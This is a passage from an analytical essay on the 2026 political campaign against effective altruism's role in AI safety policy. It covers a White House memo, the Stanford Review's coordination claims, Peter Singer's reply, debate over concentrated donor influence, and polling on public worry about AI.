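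Two days later, Gold's *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Shyam Sankar, technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, compared worry about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. He wrote that in both, a few enlightened people claim a right to restrict everyone else for their own good, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

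In the week of September 21, a memo on effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, reported that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who didn't work in the White House. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network, and accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, but the adviser did not directly tie those subjects to Amodei.

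Impartiality treats foreigners and citizens equally, so the line about foreigners misdescribes it. But an impartial donor will still send most of her money abroad, so a voter who thinks Americans should come first has a real disagreement with her. The administration's argument that the movement's ideas would let China catch up is weaker, because EA-linked groups had long supported the chip controls that Trump loosened.

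Some opponents went further and alleged that the movement planned the campaign for an AI slowdown. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes this claim. Its best evidence is an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode (formerly Encode Justice), helped organize the letter. Encode has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Guidelight's Page Hedley once worked at Longview Philanthropy.

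These connections are real, but they don't show that there was a plan. The Stanford Review notes that Longview received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, though that fund collapsed in 2022 and Hedley did not become a director at Longview until 2024. The Review also says that Anthropic supplied most of Public First's money, whereas the figures reported in June put Anthropic's share at no more than a quarter. Campaigners helped organize the letter, but they did not arrange OpenAI's security failure, and employees of competing companies had their own reasons to sign.

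### Singer's reply and criticism from the left

Peter Singer replied in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, writing that he had first taken the Defense Department's post for satire. He said the memo's author had exaggerated his importance to the movement and dug up his most controversial statements on unrelated subjects. He cited GiveWell's estimate that donations to its recommended charities will save more than 340,000 lives. He added that in a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61 percent would have put the movement's resources into relieving present suffering and only 35 percent into long-term causes, which then included AI safety.

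Singer has often criticized parts of the movement for paying too much attention to extinction, so he is not simply defending his own priorities. He still wants governments to control AI because it could do enormous harm without killing everyone, and he fears that Trump will make the issue as partisan as climate change. His column is a good answer to the claim that effective altruism is sinister, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that a small group of donors has unusual influence over AI policy. That complaint could be true even if malaria nets save as many lives as GiveWell expects.

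The movement's organizations mostly treated the attacks as a misunderstanding. Zach Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that the movement's ideas were strange enough for people to misread and that it could explain them better, Khaleej Times reported. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Giving What We Can thought it was good that the movement had no leader, but said this meant that "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

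Writers on the left attacked the movement for almost the opposite reason. In October, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) presented it as a philosophy that Silicon Valley's rich had embraced because it justified their wealth and power. While Trump's allies think the movement holds the AI industry back, Gyauch-Lewis thinks it serves the industry's owners. Both sides can cite examples, since the same circle of donors has paid for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying and invested early in Anthropic. The left's criticism explains less well why Andreessen and other rich investors spent so much to defeat candidates whom the movement's allies supported.

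### Whether a few donors steer policy

Sankar's comparison is exaggerated, since effective altruists lobby and lose votes like everyone else. But people who dislike Palantir may share his underlying worry. A few donors like Moskovitz, who don't face voters as Wiener does, can decide which policy questions get studied, who learns to answer them and which bills are ready when a crisis comes.

Defenders usually reply that somebody has to fund policy research, and that companies, unions and governments have their own interests too. CSET says its funding lets researchers choose important topics without meeting short-term targets, and that experts shape its agenda. This is a fair answer to the claim that private money alone discredits research. CSET also publishes its reports, so critics can check them.

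Concentrated funding can make expert agreement look more independent than it is. If a senator asks CSET, RAND and a Horizon fellow about the same bill and all three recommend it, she may think she has three independent opinions, though one donor has supported all three. They may still be right, and may have reached their views separately, but their agreement should persuade her less than it would if their funders were unconnected. Witnesses could help by naming their main funders when they testify. Congress could also employ more experts itself. Private fellowships partly fill the gap left when Congress stopped funding its technology assessment office in 1995.

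Industry money raises the same objection, often more strongly. Leading the Future's donors have a direct financial interest in weak rules, while most of Open Philanthropy's money came from a couple who could have kept it and who gave up any personal profit from their Anthropic stake. Defenders of the industry can answer that sincere people can also be wrong, and that companies know more about what a rule would cost. Opponents of regulation also need less influence, because blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

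### Whether the public's worry depends on effective altruism

In 2026, the number of Americans worried about AI far exceeded the movement's tens of thousands of followers. The questions differ, so the results in the table can't be combined.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Ipsos, published in March | 66 percent of adults agreed that AI development should slow down |
| Politico, reported in September | 63 percent thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity |
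| CNBC, reported in October | 52 percent of registered voters wanted companies to pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules; 32 percent did not |
| NBC exit poll, November | Two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good |

Wiblin cites another poll in which 67 percent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. He also reports that nearly 80 percent of Republicans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. This Republican support is hard to explain as loyalty to a movement whose members mostly lean left.

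Many people worry about things that effective altruists seldom stress. In CNBC's poll, 63 percent said they would oppose an AI data center within 10 miles of their home. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that voters sided against data centers in 44 of 45 local and state ballot questions with complete counts. It acknowledges that campaigns against data centers have focused on noise, electricity bills and the environment, and that it is difficult to tell how much fear of losing control of AI affected the votes. This caution is more believable because the center would benefit from claiming the result as a victory for its cause.

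The movement did, however, spend years spreading the worry about extinction. It paid researchers and helped to train journalists, and in 2023 Colson's institute was already commissioning polls that Axios and Vox reported. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the movement's New York conference in October, told AFP that without its pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He probably overstates their role, since Hinton and the heads of the AI companies have given the same warning to much larger audiences. But some of those giving the warning first met the argument through people in or near the movement.

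The administration's campaign is a rough test of whether public worry about AI depends on the movement's good name. If it does, the attacks should have reduced that worry. Forlini reported that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the attacks began, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed new security incidents in the same weeks, which could have hidden any effect. Asking worried people where they first heard about the danger, and whether they had ever heard of effective altruism, would be a better test.
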